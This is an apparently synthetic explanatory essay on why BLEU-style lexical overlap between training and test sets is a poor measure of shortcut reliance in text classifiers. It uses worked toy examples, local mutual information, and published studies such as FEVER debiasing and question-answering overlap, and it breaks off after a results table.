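# Lexical overlap between training and test data as a measure of shortcut reliance in text classifiers

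## What overlap between training and test texts is taken to show

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, safe or unsafe. Developers fit it to a training set of texts that already carry the right labels, then measure its accuracy on a test set of other labelled texts. Train-test overlap is the share of wording that the test texts have in common with the training texts. It can be computed in minutes with BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, or with a simpler count of shared phrases. Overlap alone does not show how far the classifier depends on surface features of the text, although it is tempting to read it that way. Similarly, a drop in overlap after someone rewrites the data does not by itself show that the dependence has shrunk.

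Suppose a developer collects film reviews in which the word "not" appears in most of the negative reviews and few of the positive ones. A classifier can score well on these reviews by checking for "not", but it will then label "I could not stop laughing" as negative. The word is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The shortcut works because of a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between word and label that holds in this collection but not in film reviews generally. *Shortcut reliance* is the degree to which the trained classifier's predictions depend on the shortcut. It is a property of the model, not the data, since two classifiers trained on the same reviews can depend on "not" to very different degrees. *Debiasing* means changing the data or the training procedure so that a model depends less on shortcuts, for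 instance by adding positive reviews that contain "not".

Negation words predict the label in some well-known datasets. In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction in a model given only the hypotheses. These cues come from the annotators who wrote the examples. They produced most of their contradictory hypotheses by negating the premise, according to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023).

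*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) assumes that test data differ from training data only in P(S | Y), the probability of the shortcut S given the label Y. In the film example, "not" might appear in 80 per cent of negative training reviews and 30 per cent of negative test reviews, while everything else about how people write reviews stays the same. The shortcut is therefore a relation between a word and a label, and a count of shared words doesn't include labels.

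### The BLEU score

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations automatically by comparing them with human translations. The machine's output is called the *candidate* and the human translation is called the *reference*. Researchers later applied BLEU to other kinds of generated text. For example, *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (Sharma, El Asri and colleagues, 2017) applies it to the replies of dialogue systems.

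An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the number of n-grams in the candidates that also occur in their references, divided by the total number of n-grams in the candidates. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so that repetition doesn't inflate the precision. This cap, known as clipping, lowers the single-word precision of the candidate "not not not not" against the reference "it is not bad" from 4/4 to 1/4.

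BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the total length of the candidates and r that of the references. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. If the precisions are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their product is 0.024 and its fourth root is 0.394, so the score is 39.4 if the candidates are long enough. If the candidates total 900 words and the references 1,000, BP is e^(−0.111), or about 0.895, and the score drops to 35.2. Because the precisions are multiplied, a single zero makes the score zero, which is one reason BLEU scores are erratic on small collections.

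Corpus BLEU sums the matches over the whole set of texts before it divides, so, as *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) points out, it is a corpus-level measure by definition. Averaging the scores of individual texts usually gives a different number.

### Training texts as references

To apply the formula to a dataset, a researcher uses the test texts as the candidates and the training texts as the references. A high score then means that much of the test wording, including some longer phrases, also occurs in the training texts.

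In translation, BLEU compares each candidate with a reference translation of the same source sentence. A test review has no corresponding training review, so researchers must choose which training reviews to use as references. If they use the entire training set, almost any common phrase will match somewhere. The brevity penalty will also have practically no effect, because the usual implementation compares the candidate's length with that of the reference closest to it in length, and thousands of reviews will always include one of about the right length. If they use only the most similar training reviews, the score measures overlap with those reviews alone. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced the mathematics model Minerva, split the training data into 500-word chunks and computed the BLEU score of test questions and answers against them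 to look for leaked test material. Under the standard formula, the brevity penalty would multiply the score of a 50-word question against a 500-word chunk by about 0.0001, so anyone who splits the data this way must also decide how to treat length. The statement "BLEU between the splits was 22" doesn't specify which references were used or how length was treated.

An early use of BLEU against a training set was to check for copying. *Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019) compared twelve programs that generate product reviews. All but one, a general language model from Google, had trained on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. To measure memorisation, the team scored each generated review with BLEU, using its nearest neighbours in the training set as references, and averaged the scores for each program. The averages ranged from 0.05 for the Google model to 0.75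 for a generator called Contexts to Sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team concluded that the generators generally did not memorise the training set.

An average of 0.75 is compatible with that conclusion because Contexts to Sequences repeatedly produced phrases like "i love the characters and the story", which match almost any collection of book reviews. Its lexical diversity was by far the lowest of the twelve generators. Across all twelve, BLEU against the training reviews correlated at 0.99 with BLEU against real reviews from outside the training set, and copying cannot explain overlap with text that a generator never saw. The score therefore could not distinguish copying from conventional phrasing, even though the team had chosen it to detect copying by a generator. Nobody in the study used it to examine which cues a classifier depended on.

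### Other ways to count shared wording

Most published checks of train-test overlap use a simpler measure than BLEU. One is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Compared as sets of words, "a good film" and "not a good film" share three of four words, so their similarity is 0.75, even though they should get opposite labels.

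Jaccard similarity compares two texts, so comparing two collections requires a rule for combining the scores. *CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a synthetic training set for reasoning models, finds the highest n-gram Jaccard similarity between each training question and any test question, then averages over the training questions. *Nearest-neighbour overlap* is more commonly measured in the opposite direction. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) finds the most similar training text for each test text and averages those similarities over the test set. The direction can change the result greatly. If all 100 questions in a test set were copied word for word into a training set of 10,000 otherwise unrelated questions, the average over training questions would be about 0.01, and the average over test questions would be 1.

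Researchers can also choose the similarity function. *Memorization vs. Generalization* uses the cosine between counts of words and short phrases, which is 1 when two texts contain the same items in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. It first removes stop words, which are very common words that many text-processing tools discard. Standard lists of stop words often include "not" and "no", and a measure that uses such a list would ignore the word on which the film-review classifier depends.

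Some researchers look at the highest similarity between test and training texts instead of the average. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compares 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 chunks of subtitles under four similarity measures, and reports that no test question reaches a similarity of 0.8 with any of them. This is a sensible way to look for near-duplicates, but it says little about shortcuts, because a single shared word can serve as a shortcut even when two texts are otherwise very different.

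The last common measure is the share of test n-grams, or of distinct test words, that never occur in training. *Towards English* (2026) presents a corpus for translating legal texts between English and Mizo, a language of north-east India. It reports that 82.5 per cent of the distinct English words in its 1,000 test pairs also occur in training, so 17.5 per cent are new. For Mizo, 20.3 per cent are new. The corpus's compilers had already removed any training sentence that shared more than 90 per cent of its words with a test sentence. Even without near-copies, then, about four fifths of the test vocabulary can occur in training, including common words such as "not" that a classifier could use as a shortcut.

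### Overlap inside a single example

Much of the research on shortcuts uses "lexical overlap" to mean within-example overlap, which is wording shared between two parts of one example rather than between training and test data. For instance, every word of the hypothesis "the cat chased the dog" occurs in the premise "the dog chased the cat", so a classifier that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get the pair wrong. If this were a test pair and none of its words occurred in the training set, it would have complete within-example overlap but no train-test overlap.

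The 2023 survey lists "lexical overlap" among the biases of datasets in this sense, and puts the link between negation words and labels under a separate heading, "lexical correlations". *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) has a section on measuring "reliance on lexical overlap", but the overlap is between the two texts of a pair, and it measures this reliance by comparing the model's performance on pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and pairs where it fails. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) also counts the BLEU score between premise and hypothesis among the spurious features that earlier researchers had identified.

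There is good evidence that models exploit within-example overlap, but because it is also called "lexical overlap", readers may mistake this evidence for support for the use of train-test overlap. The evidence doesn't support that use. A classifier can compute within-example overlap from the text it is labeling, so it could use that overlap as a shortcut. Train-test overlap is a property of two collections, which a trained classifier has no access to when it labels a text.

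### Two claims, and what they assume

Two claims are at stake.

Claim A: high overlap between training and test texts indicates that a classifier relies on shortcuts.

Claim B: a fall in that overlap after debiasing indicates that the classifier relies on shortcuts less.

High overlap is evidence that a classifier relies on a shortcut only if the shared wording includes a feature that predicts the label in both sets, and the classifier learned that feature in training and uses it where better evidence is available. For a drop in overlap after rewriting to show that this reliance has fallen, the rewriting must have removed the predictive feature and not just the wording around it. Researchers must also have retrained the classifier on the new data, and it must not have learned a different shortcut instead. If they rewrite only the test set, overlap falls but the classifier does not change,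 so it relies on a word such as "not" as much as before.

A model does not necessarily use a shortcut that is available in its training data. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested availability and use separately on GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice items in which the right answer is a passage of genuine source text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model in training might learn to spot the genuine text and skip the reasoning. A classifier that saw only five surface statistics, such as the rate of rare words, could tell right options from wrong ones slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.562 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xin then trained one small language model on the original items and another on a version in which every option, right or wrong, had been reworded in the same way. When a wrong option in its original wording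 replaced a reworded one in the test, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, so training on the original items had not increased reliance on the shortcut.

This is weak evidence that models ignore such cues. Xin ran each training only once, for sixty steps, and the two models scored between 19 and 30 per cent overall across the three versions of the test, which used four-option questions where guessing gives 25 per cent. Models that have barely learned the task have had little chance to learn a shortcut. The design is more valuable than the result because it separates whether a cue is present from whether a model uses it, and tests the model only on the second.

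The argument for measuring overlap anyway is that it is easy to compute, it needs no access to the model, and a model cannot match wording that is absent. If "not" never occurs in the test set, no classifier can use its presence to label a test text. This argument is sound for particular words and phrases, but it is weaker for a classifier built on a pretrained language model, which may treat "never" much like "not" even if only one of them occurred in its labelled training data. It does not apply to shortcuts that are not n-grams, such as text length. The statistic may also be useful as a warning about a dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, treats the success of any of its own simple probes as a reason to scrutinize the benchmark rather than the model.

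### What researchers have published

Few papers appear to present a fall in corpus BLEU between training and test sets as evidence of debiasing, and no published study appears to have checked that score against a direct measure of a classifier's shortcut reliance. Closely related practices do exist, however.

*Casual as an Anchor* (2026) compares three training sets for a system that rewrites sentences at a different level of formality. GYAFC, an established dataset, has a 1-gram overlap of 0.771 with the test set and a 5-gram overlap of 0.016. For 3LF, the paper's own dataset, the figures are 0.401 and 0.001. The geometric mean of the 1-gram to 4-gram overlaps, which is how BLEU would combine them before clipping and the brevity penalty, would be about 26 for GYAFC and 6 for 3LF on a 100-point scale. The paper concludes that its gains "cannot be attributed to surface-level lexical memorization".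 That is fair for long strings, but two fifths of single words are still shared, so the overlap figures are much weaker evidence about single-word cues. The task is also rewriting rather than classification.

In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) used a different data statistic as evidence of debiasing. Their classifiers decide whether the idea behind a sentence in a scientific peer review came from a person, a language model or both. The team suspected that style revealed the answer, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the machine-written test sentences twice, first to neutralise style and then to reduce each sentence to a plain statement of its point. They then counted surface markers in the part of the test set built with GPT-4o. The share of sentences with hedges such as "may" fell from 23.9 per cent to 0.5 per cent after the first rewriting and was 0.7 per cent after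 the second.

The team also tested the models, which an overlap score alone does not do. On the same part of the data, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of the team's best system fell from 93.6 to 79.2 after the first rewriting and to 67.2 after the second. The second fall was nearly as large as the first. Hedges had almost disappeared after the first rewriting, but other markers, including numbered references and the language of suggestion, were still declining. Someone tracking only hedges would therefore have thought the first rewriting was enough. The drop in F1 suggests that the classifiers had depended on style, but it may also have other causes. GPT-4o could have lost some content while rewriting, and the team left the human-written reviews untouched, so rewriting itself became a new difference between the groups.

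Researchers have tested BLEU as a measure of the quality of generated text by comparing it with human judgement, and the results varied with the setting. According to Sharma and colleagues, earlier studies had found that BLEU correlated well with human ratings in machine translation, the task it was made for. Their own test, on individual sentences from dialogue systems, gave a rank correlation of about −0.32 on one restaurant dataset and close to zero on another. Gârbacea and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between BLEU and human evaluators across their twelve review generators.

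## A worked example: how the BLEU score moves while the shortcut does not

Three short film reviews can show how the BLEU score changes while the shortcut stays the same. The training set contains "the acting was not good" (negative) and "the acting was very good" (positive). The test set contains one review, "the acting was not bad" (positive).

The test review is the candidate, and both training reviews are references. Four of the candidate's five words match (all except "bad"), so p₁ is 4/5. It also matches on 3 of its 4 two-word runs, 2 of its 3 three-word runs, and 1 of its 2 four-word runs ("the acting was not"). The product of 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 is 1/5, whose fourth root is 0.669. Every review has five words, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 66.9.

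Two classifiers could both label the training reviews perfectly. One has learned that "not" means negative, so it gets the test review wrong, while the other handles negation correctly and gets it right. The BLEU score is 66.9 in either case.

Suppose the developer now replaces the training reviews with "she did not like it" (negative) and "he loved every minute" (positive). The only match left is "not", so the precisions are 1/5, 0, 0 and 0, and BLEU is 0. But "not" still occurs only in the negative review, and a classifier that relies on it still mislabels the test review. Treating a fall in overlap as debiasing would therefore mean counting this change as a complete success even though the shortcut remains. The data are arguably worse than before. In the original pair only "not" and "very" separated the two labels, whereas the new reviews have no words in common, so each of their nine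 words predicts its label perfectly.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps the original pair and adds "the plot was not bad" (positive) and "the plot was very bad" (negative). Every word now occurs equally often under both labels, so no single word predicts the label, and a classifier has to combine at least two words to get all four reviews right. All the words, two-word runs and three-word runs of the test review now match, along with one of its two four-word runs. The product of the precisions is 1/2, and BLEU rises to 84.1, whereas it fell when the data gained single-word cues.

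A real dataset would not swing between 0 and 84, but what drives the swings here is also present in large collections.

### What the formula leaves out

BLEU is calculated only from two collections of texts, so it does not depend on their labels or on any classifier's predictions. If the developer swaps the labels of the original training pair, "not" predicts positive and a classifier that relies on "not" gets the test review right, but BLEU is still 66.9.

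FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset, provides a real parallel. Each example pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia, and a classifier must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 61.7 per cent accuracy from the claims alone, where always giving the same answer would score 33.3. Many refuted claims could be identified by negations such as "did not". The team then took 239 examples and wrote a new claim and new evidence for each, so that every claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, and no phrase in a claim could predict the label.

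The new test set had complete vocabulary overlap with the original dataset. Three classifiers that had scored between 80.8 and 86.2 per cent on ordinary FEVER examples scored between 55.9 and 58.7 per cent on the new ones, where guessing between the two labels gives 50 per cent. Vocabulary overlap did not predict this drop, though part of it may have come from other differences between the hand-written and original examples.

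Schuster and colleagues also debiased the training without changing the text, by giving extra weight to claims in which a giveaway phrase occurred with an unexpected label. This raised the accuracy of two classifiers on the new examples by a modest 3.4 and 3.3 points. Any overlap score between the training and test texts would have been the same before and after the reweighting.

### Long phrases, topics and function words

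Three of the four precisions in BLEU measure matches of two or more words, while the shortcut in the toy example is a single word. If the test review becomes "the camerawork was not bad", no three-word run matches the original training pair and BLEU drops from 66.9 to 0. A classifier that relies only on "not" still gives the same answer. Measures based on longer runs are even less sensitive to single-word cues. *CHIMERA* reports no overlap in runs of 13 words between its training questions and two benchmarks, but such a measure could not have detected a one-word cue.

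The problem with short matches is that most are uninformative. Ethayarajh and Sadigh (2020), in *BLEU Neighbors*, estimate the quality of a generated sentence by using BLEU to find similar training sentences and averaging their human ratings. They leave out single-word precision because random sentences often share stop words, and they found that this brought their estimates closer to human judgement. They also warn that common phrases like "on the" can exaggerate similarity. Leaving out single-word precision suits their purpose, but in a search for shortcuts it would remove the only part of BLEU in which "not" counts by itself.

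Stock phrases, like those of the review generators, can be as misleading as stop words. In *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019), a study of paraphrasing, one input question begins "what would happen if" and is about hiring two private detectives to spy on each other. A question about the earth colliding with a black hole scored between 0.2 and 0.25 against it, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it begins with the same four words. A real paraphrase that begins "would i be able to hire" scored lower.

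### Why larger training sets score higher

With several references, the clipping cap for an n-gram is its largest count in any one of them. An additional reference can raise this cap but can't lower it, and the denominator depends only on the test texts. Adding training texts to the reference pool therefore never lowers a clipped precision.

A larger pool can lower the score only through the brevity penalty. If a ten-word test review has a single seven-word reference, there is no penalty. Adding a twelve-word reference, which is closer in length, changes the penalty to e^(1 − 12/10), or about 0.82. With thousands of training texts, this rarely matters.

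Translation experiments show how much extra references can raise a BLEU score. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, scored the same human translations at 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that a second reference raised one English–Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. Extra references can even reverse a ranking. In *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023), a fine-tuned BLOOMz model led GPT-3.5 by 34.46 to 22.94 with one reference, but GPT-3.5 led by 52.37 to 49.05 when the same translations were scored against several.

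*On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the growth when each text is a single word. The chance that a word with probability P occurs in a reference set of |R| randomly drawn texts is 1 − (1 − P)^|R|. If P is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent with 100 references, 63 per cent with 1,000 and more than 99.9 per cent with 10,000. Longer n-grams follow the same pattern, but they are rarer, so they need more text to saturate.

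This matters for debiasing because the common methods, filtering and augmentation, change the size of the training set. Deleting half the training reviews at random will usually lower BLEU but leave the correlation between "not" and negative reviews about the same.

### One corpus, several scores

The table shows how the choice of references and the direction of the comparison change the score for the toy corpus, without smoothing.

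| Rule | Original pair | Replacement pair | Original pair plus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all training reviews as references | 66.9 | 0 | 84.1 |
| Use only the most similar training review | 66.9 | 0 | 66.9 |
| Average the scores against each training review | 33.4 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Score the training reviews against the test review | 48.4 | 0 | 33.6 |

Pooling gives the highest score for the enlarged set because the test review can match "the acting was not" in one training review and "was not bad" in another. In their dialogue study, Sharma and colleagues used the second rule, which scores each output against its references one at a time and keeps the highest score. Under this rule, the two added reviews don't change the score because neither is closer to the test review than "the acting was not good" already was.

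Under the third rule, using more references can lower the score. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reports this for MultiWOZ and EMPATHIC, two dialogue datasets with varied references. In the E2E dataset, the references for each input were so similar that their number made little difference.

The fourth rule reverses the comparison. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) uses both directions to evaluate text generators. It treats how much of the generated wording occurs in the real texts as analogous to precision, and how much of the real wording the generator covers as analogous to recall.

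Depending on the rule, the two added reviews can make the score rise, stay the same or fall. A fall is in the right direction, but the weaker shortcut doesn't cause it. If the developer had labelled both "not" reviews negative and both "very" reviews positive, "not" would still be a perfect shortcut and every number in the table would be the same. The replacement pair scores 0 under every rule, even though "not" predicts the label perfectly.

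Before counting n-grams, a program must split the text into tokens. Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, compare "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". If the program splits only at spaces, the two share one two-token run and nothing longer. If it also separates the brackets, they share three two-token runs, two three-token runs and one four-token run. This choice of tokenisation changes the score by more than 15 points under one version of BLEU and nearly 40 under another.

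The effect is smaller on complete test sets. Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of preparing the same translations. Replacing rare words with a placeholder had a larger effect on Finnish, raising the score from 22.2 to 25.4, because unrelated rare words then match each other. Tokenisation can also hide or reveal the shortcut. A program that splits off "n't" will find it in both "didn't" and "wasn't", while one that splits only at spaces will treat the two as unrelated words.

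**Smoothing.** The replacement pair scores 0 only if the program leaves zero precisions as they are, and many programs replace them with small positive values. The widely used program sacreBLEU does so by default with a rule called exponential decay, as *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) notes, and this gives the replacement pair 10.7. Another rule in Gros and colleagues' survey adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the first, and gives 24.0. A variant that adds one to the first as well gives 27.3. All three scores are still far below the original pair's, so smoothing reduces the misleading gap between the pairs but doesn't remove it.

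Corpus BLEU can differ from the average of the BLEU scores for each text. If a second test review, "the acting was truly superb", is added to the original example, corpus BLEU is 48.4, but the average over the two reviews is 33.4 because the second review has no matching four-word run and scores 0 on its own. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain the general reason in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*. Each corpus precision is a ratio of sums, which equals the mean of the separate ratios only in special cases, such as when the texts have equal length. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of four such ratios, so the two methods can disagree even when the lengths are equal, as they are here.

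The terminology adds to the confusion, since *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) uses the name "corpus-BLEU" for an average of sentence scores. Gros and colleagues applied seven published versions of BLEU to the same 5,000 pairs of code comments. The results ranged from 21.2 to 24.8, and all three corpus-level versions gave higher scores than the four that average sentence scores.

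Post addressed this in translation by having sacreBLEU print its settings, including the number of references, the tokenisation and the smoothing. Anyone reporting a BLEU score between training and test sets would also need to state the direction of the comparison, the rule for combining references and the size of the training set.

### Controls for size and for ordinary overlap

The simplest control is to compare samples of equal size. In the toy corpus, a developer can compute the pooled BLEU score for each of the six possible pairs in the enlarged set of four reviews, then average the scores. The average is 36.9, compared with 66.9 for the original two reviews, so the apparent rise was an effect of size. The estimate is noisy because three of the six pairs score 0. Averaging over many samples reduces the noise. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), which uses BLEU to measure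 how similar the texts in a set are, averages over 20 random samples of model outputs, each the same size as the set of human examples.

Datasets with the same number of texts can still differ in total length, so *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also cuts texts to a common length before comparing instruction datasets. Matching the number and length of texts doesn't help with the replacement pair, which already has the same number of reviews as the original and almost the same number of words.

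A *random-split baseline* shows how much overlap to expect from texts of a given kind. The researcher pools the training and test texts, randomly splits them into sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the score, preferably repeating the process many times. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell whether a score is high.

Gros and colleagues took similar measurements on the comments programmers write to describe code. Comments from two different software projects had an average BLEU of about 3. Comments on different functions within the same class, a small unit of a program, averaged about 22, which was close to the best published results for comment-writing systems on some datasets.

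Long matches also have a base rate. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026), a study of language models with an n-gram memory, found that 11.0 per cent of the 13-token sequences in its held-out text also occurred in the training split. The matches were unevenly spread, and 269 of the 8,192 held-out passages had more than half of their sequences in training.

One split may not be representative. Gros and colleagues tried a simple program that finds the most similar code in the training set and copies its comment. The program's BLEU score against the true comments ranged from 20.6 to 48.4 across ten splits of the same dataset.

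A BLEU score close to the random-split baseline shows that the test texts are about as similar to the training texts as a random sample would be, but the dataset may still contain shortcuts. If "not" appears mostly in negative reviews throughout the collection, a random split will leave that correlation in both the training and test sets.

### Scores for each class

A researcher can account for labels by computing BLEU separately against the training texts of each class. In the original toy example, the positive test review scores 66.9 against the negative training review and 0 against the positive one, or 39.8 with exponential smoothing. Its wording is closer to the wrong class, so a classifier that relies on surface wording may misclassify it.

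With the replacement pair, both scores are 0 without smoothing, and the warning disappears. With smoothing, the score is 10.7 against the negative review and still 0 against the positive one, so the test review again scores higher against the wrong class.

Without smoothing, the enlarged training set scores 70.7 against the two negative reviews and 0 against the two positive ones, so the warning persists even though no single word predicts the label any more. Exponential smoothing raises the score against the positive reviews to 63.9. The gap between the classes is then about 7 points, compared with 27 for the original pair, which is a change in the right direction.

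Per-class BLEU partly accounts for labels, but it still mixes the shortcut with every other difference between the classes. If most negative reviews in a collection are of horror films, the two scores will differ because of shortcut words such as "blood" and "haunted", but also because of words a classifier ought to use, such as "dull" and "brilliant". The scores don't identify which words are responsible, and the calculation still doesn't involve the model.

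### Linking words to labels

*Local mutual information*, or LMI, measures how strongly a particular word or phrase is associated with a label. Schuster and colleagues define it for an n-gram w and a label l as:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the share of all n-gram occurrences that are w in a text labelled l. The fraction compares how often l accompanies w with how common l is overall. If w makes l neither more nor less likely, the logarithm is zero. The factor p(w, l) gives more weight to frequent n-grams. p(l | w) alone would favour rare ones, since an n-gram that occurs only once always predicts its label perfectly.

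In the original training pair, "not" accounts for one of ten words and occurs only with the negative label, and the negative review contains half of all words. The LMI between "not" and that label is therefore 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069. It is 0.065 in the replacement pair, where "not" still predicts the label, and exactly 0 in the enlarged set, where it no longer does. BLEU for the same three datasets is 66.9, 0 and 84.1, so only LMI tracks this shortcut.

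In FEVER, "did not" had the highest LMI with the refuted label, and 83 per cent of its occurrences in training were in refuted claims. The share was 90 per cent in the development set, which served as the test set, so a classifier that learned the cue in training would have scored better by using it. Reweighting the training claims reduced the training share to 35 per cent, about what chance gives with three labels, and the LMI to a tenth of its earlier value.

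LMI scores individual phrases, so researchers can also use it to compare datasets. *FaVIQ* (2021), which builds fact-checking claims from questions people had asked, reports that the top phrases for refuted claims in FEVER all contain negative expressions, while those in one part of its own data are phrases like "of the" and "started in". *AmbiFC* (2021), another fact-checking dataset based on real questions, counts only two-word phrases with more than 50 occurrences, to exclude chance associations. A classifier given only the AmbiFC claims reached 62.2 per cent accuracy, barely above the 60.5 per cent from always choosing the most common label.

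Words that express the reviewer's opinion, such as "brilliant" in positive reviews, would have a high LMI, so someone has to judge which associations are spurious. Like BLEU, LMI misses shortcuts that are not n-grams.

A high LMI also does not establish that a model uses the word. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) ranked the words in the training data by LMI and found mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation at the top. They then used an attribution method to estimate how much each word contributed to the predictions of BERT classifiers on two tasks. The most influential word was among the top 5 per cent by LMI in 25.3 per cent of natural language inference examples and 10.8 per cent of FEVER examples. Du and colleagues concluded that the models overuse such words. But LMI favours common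 words by design, so some of these matches would occur by chance, and in most examples the most influential word was outside the top group.

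## Experiments in which scores rose with overlap

The strongest support for claim A comes from experiments in which models scored higher on test items that resembled their training data. None of these experiments used corpus BLEU, and many involved question answering or summarisation instead of classification. They leave little doubt that overlap can inflate a score. But claim A is about shortcuts, and the higher scores may have other causes, since a model can also do well on a familiar item because it remembers the answer or because the item is easy.

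### Test items sorted by similarity

In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor fine-tuned BERT on four datasets and checked whether its score depended on how closely a test item resembled the most similar training text. In the two classification datasets, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST2) or whether a biomedical text concerns interactions between proteins (BC3ACT). In the other two, it marks the names of genes (BC2GM) or chemicals (ChEMU) in a text.

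The team measured similarity by comparing single words and sorted the test items into four bands. The table gives each band's F1 score and, in brackets, its share of the test items.

| Similarity | BC2GM | ChEMU | BC3ACT | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 74.5 (19.8%) | no items | 56.4 (47.0%) | 66.7 (1.1%) |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82.4 (74.1%) | 85.6 (10.0%) | 59.9 (51.0%) | 93.8 (66.8%) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 87.1 (5.1%) | 93.7 (60.0%) | 63.0 (2.0%) | 92.5 (28.7%) |
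| 0.75 and above | 78.5 (0.9%) | 96.7 (30.0%) | no items | 96.9 (3.5%) |

The rise is clearest in the two named-entity recognition tasks. It persists when the team divides the test items into four equal-sized groups by similarity. From the least similar group to the most similar, F1 rises from 75.4 to 85.9 for genes and from 91.3 to 97.3 for chemicals. The low score in the top band for genes comes from only 47 items. Much of the drop is due to six of these items, which also appear word for word in the training set, so BERT made mistakes even on texts it had trained on.

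The evidence from the two classification tasks is much weaker. The lowest SST2 band contains only about 20 sentences, and BERT got three of them wrong. When the sentences are split into four equal groups, from least to most similar to the training data, accuracy is 92.8, 93.2, 94.1 and 92.9 per cent, which is practically flat.

In BC3ACT, F1 rises with similarity, but accuracy falls from 85.8 per cent in the lowest similarity band to 77.5 in the third. The team suggests that class balance may explain this, because positive test texts are rare and resemble the training set more than negative ones do. The published precision, recall and accuracy support that explanation, since they imply that positives make up about 11 per cent of the lowest band and 18 per cent of the next. F1 tends to rise when positives become more common. If BERT's error rates had been the same in both bands, F1 would have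 risen from 56.4 to about 68. It rose only to 59.9, because BERT wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the negatives in the second band and 14 per cent in the first. The rise in F1 therefore doesn't show that similarity helped the classifier.

Discarding stop words also makes the similarity measure a poor fit for sentiment. The training text "good movie" and the test text "it's still not a good movie" have a similarity of 1, but a classifier that copied the training text's label would misclassify the test text.

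The team's other experiment compares two ways of splitting a whole dataset, which is closer to what a corpus-level score measures. The task in AIMed is to decide whether two marked proteins in a sentence interact. A sentence that names several proteins can appear several times with different pairs marked, so a random split puts almost identical texts on both sides. When the team kept each source document on one side, average similarity in three-word runs fell from 73 to 21 per cent, and the F1 scores of three models fell by 13.0 to 13.8 points. Placeholders had replaced the protein names, so the models could not have memorized those, but they could have memorized sentences, benefited from familiar topics, or learned a cue that works only within a document.

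### Questions with answers in the training set

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found much larger differences in three sets of factual questions. In Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, 63.6 per cent of test questions had an answer that was also the answer to a training question, and 32.5 per cent had a paraphrase in training with the same answer. The corresponding figures were 71.7 and 33.6 per cent for TriviaQA, and 57.9 and 27.5 per cent for WebQuestions.

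A program matched the answers, but people judged whether questions were paraphrases, using a sample of 1,000 test questions from each dataset. An n-gram count would have missed some of the paraphrased pairs, although most were easy to spot. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. In one such pair, both questions are about which actor played Pink in *The Wall*, but one has "pink floyd" before the title and the other has "the movie".

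Lewis and colleagues then divided the test questions into three subsets: repeated questions, new questions whose answers occur in training, and new questions with new answers. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each system answered correctly.

| System | All | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
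| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
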